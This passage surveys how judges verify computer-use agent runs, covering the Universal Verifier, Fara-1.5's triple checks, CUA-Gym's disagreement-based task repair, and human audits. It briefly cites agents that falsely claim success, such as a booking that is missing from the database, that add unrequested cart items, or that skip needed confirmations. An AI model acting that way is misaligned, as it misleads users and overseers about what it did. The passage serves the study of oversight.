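The errors that survive a unanimous vote come largely from accepting the agent's claims, so changing what the judge looks at may help more than adding judges. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. Their judge, the Universal Verifier, writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run. For each criterion, it picks the most relevant screenshots from the whole run and gives them more weight than the agent's claims. It also searches separately for things the user never asked for, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.

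On 106 web runs labelled by outside annotators, the Universal Verifier passed 8% of the failed runs. Two older judges using the same model, GPT-5.2, passed 26% and 28%, so the design made a difference. The Universal Verifier also rejected about 31% of the successful runs, while the older judges rejected 29% and 18%. Because only about one run in six had succeeded, roughly four in ten of the runs the Universal Verifier accepted were failures, compared with about two in three for the older judges.

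Rosset and colleagues can also run the last stages of their judge several times and take a majority vote, but they do this to reduce random variation, not as the main defence against false successes.

*Fara-1.5* (2026), a successor to Fara-7B, uses the Universal Verifier as one of three checks, and a run must pass all three to enter the training data. Unlike judges voting on one question, the three verifiers check different things. One checks whether the agent completed the task, and another whether it stopped to consult the user where it should have. If the agent books the right table without asking for a confirmation it needed, the verifiers should disagree, and their disagreement is a reason to reject the run rather than a sign of uncertainty. A developer who treated such a run as "no verdict" would lose a clear example of bad behaviour.

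For tasks in simulated applications, *Fara-1.5* uses stronger evidence than screenshots. It compares the application's database before and after the run, and a language model judges whether the agent made all the changes the user asked for and no others. If an agent claims to have made a booking but didn't, the booking will be missing from the database.

Disagreement can also show that the check itself is faulty. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which builds practice tasks for computer-use agents, has Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt each new task several times. A program scores every attempt, and a vision-language model judges the final screenshot against a checklist. The two checks can catch different errors. For example, a program might confirm that a chart contains the right numbers without checking for axis labels. If the program's average score is far from the model's, the task goes back for repair, with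 the point of disagreement as feedback. Lasting disagreement may mean that the program checks too little or that the task is ambiguous, and in either case fixing the task is better than repeatedly discarding runs.

None of these uses of disagreement detects the runs on which every judge makes the same mistake. People have to check some of the unanimous verdicts to find those. If they checked 200 unanimous passes and 10% were wrong, the standard error would be about two percentage points, which is precise enough for a developer to see whether the filter is working. The checkers would need time and good evidence, because people also mistake failed runs for successes. When Rosset and colleagues showed their annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 17% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.
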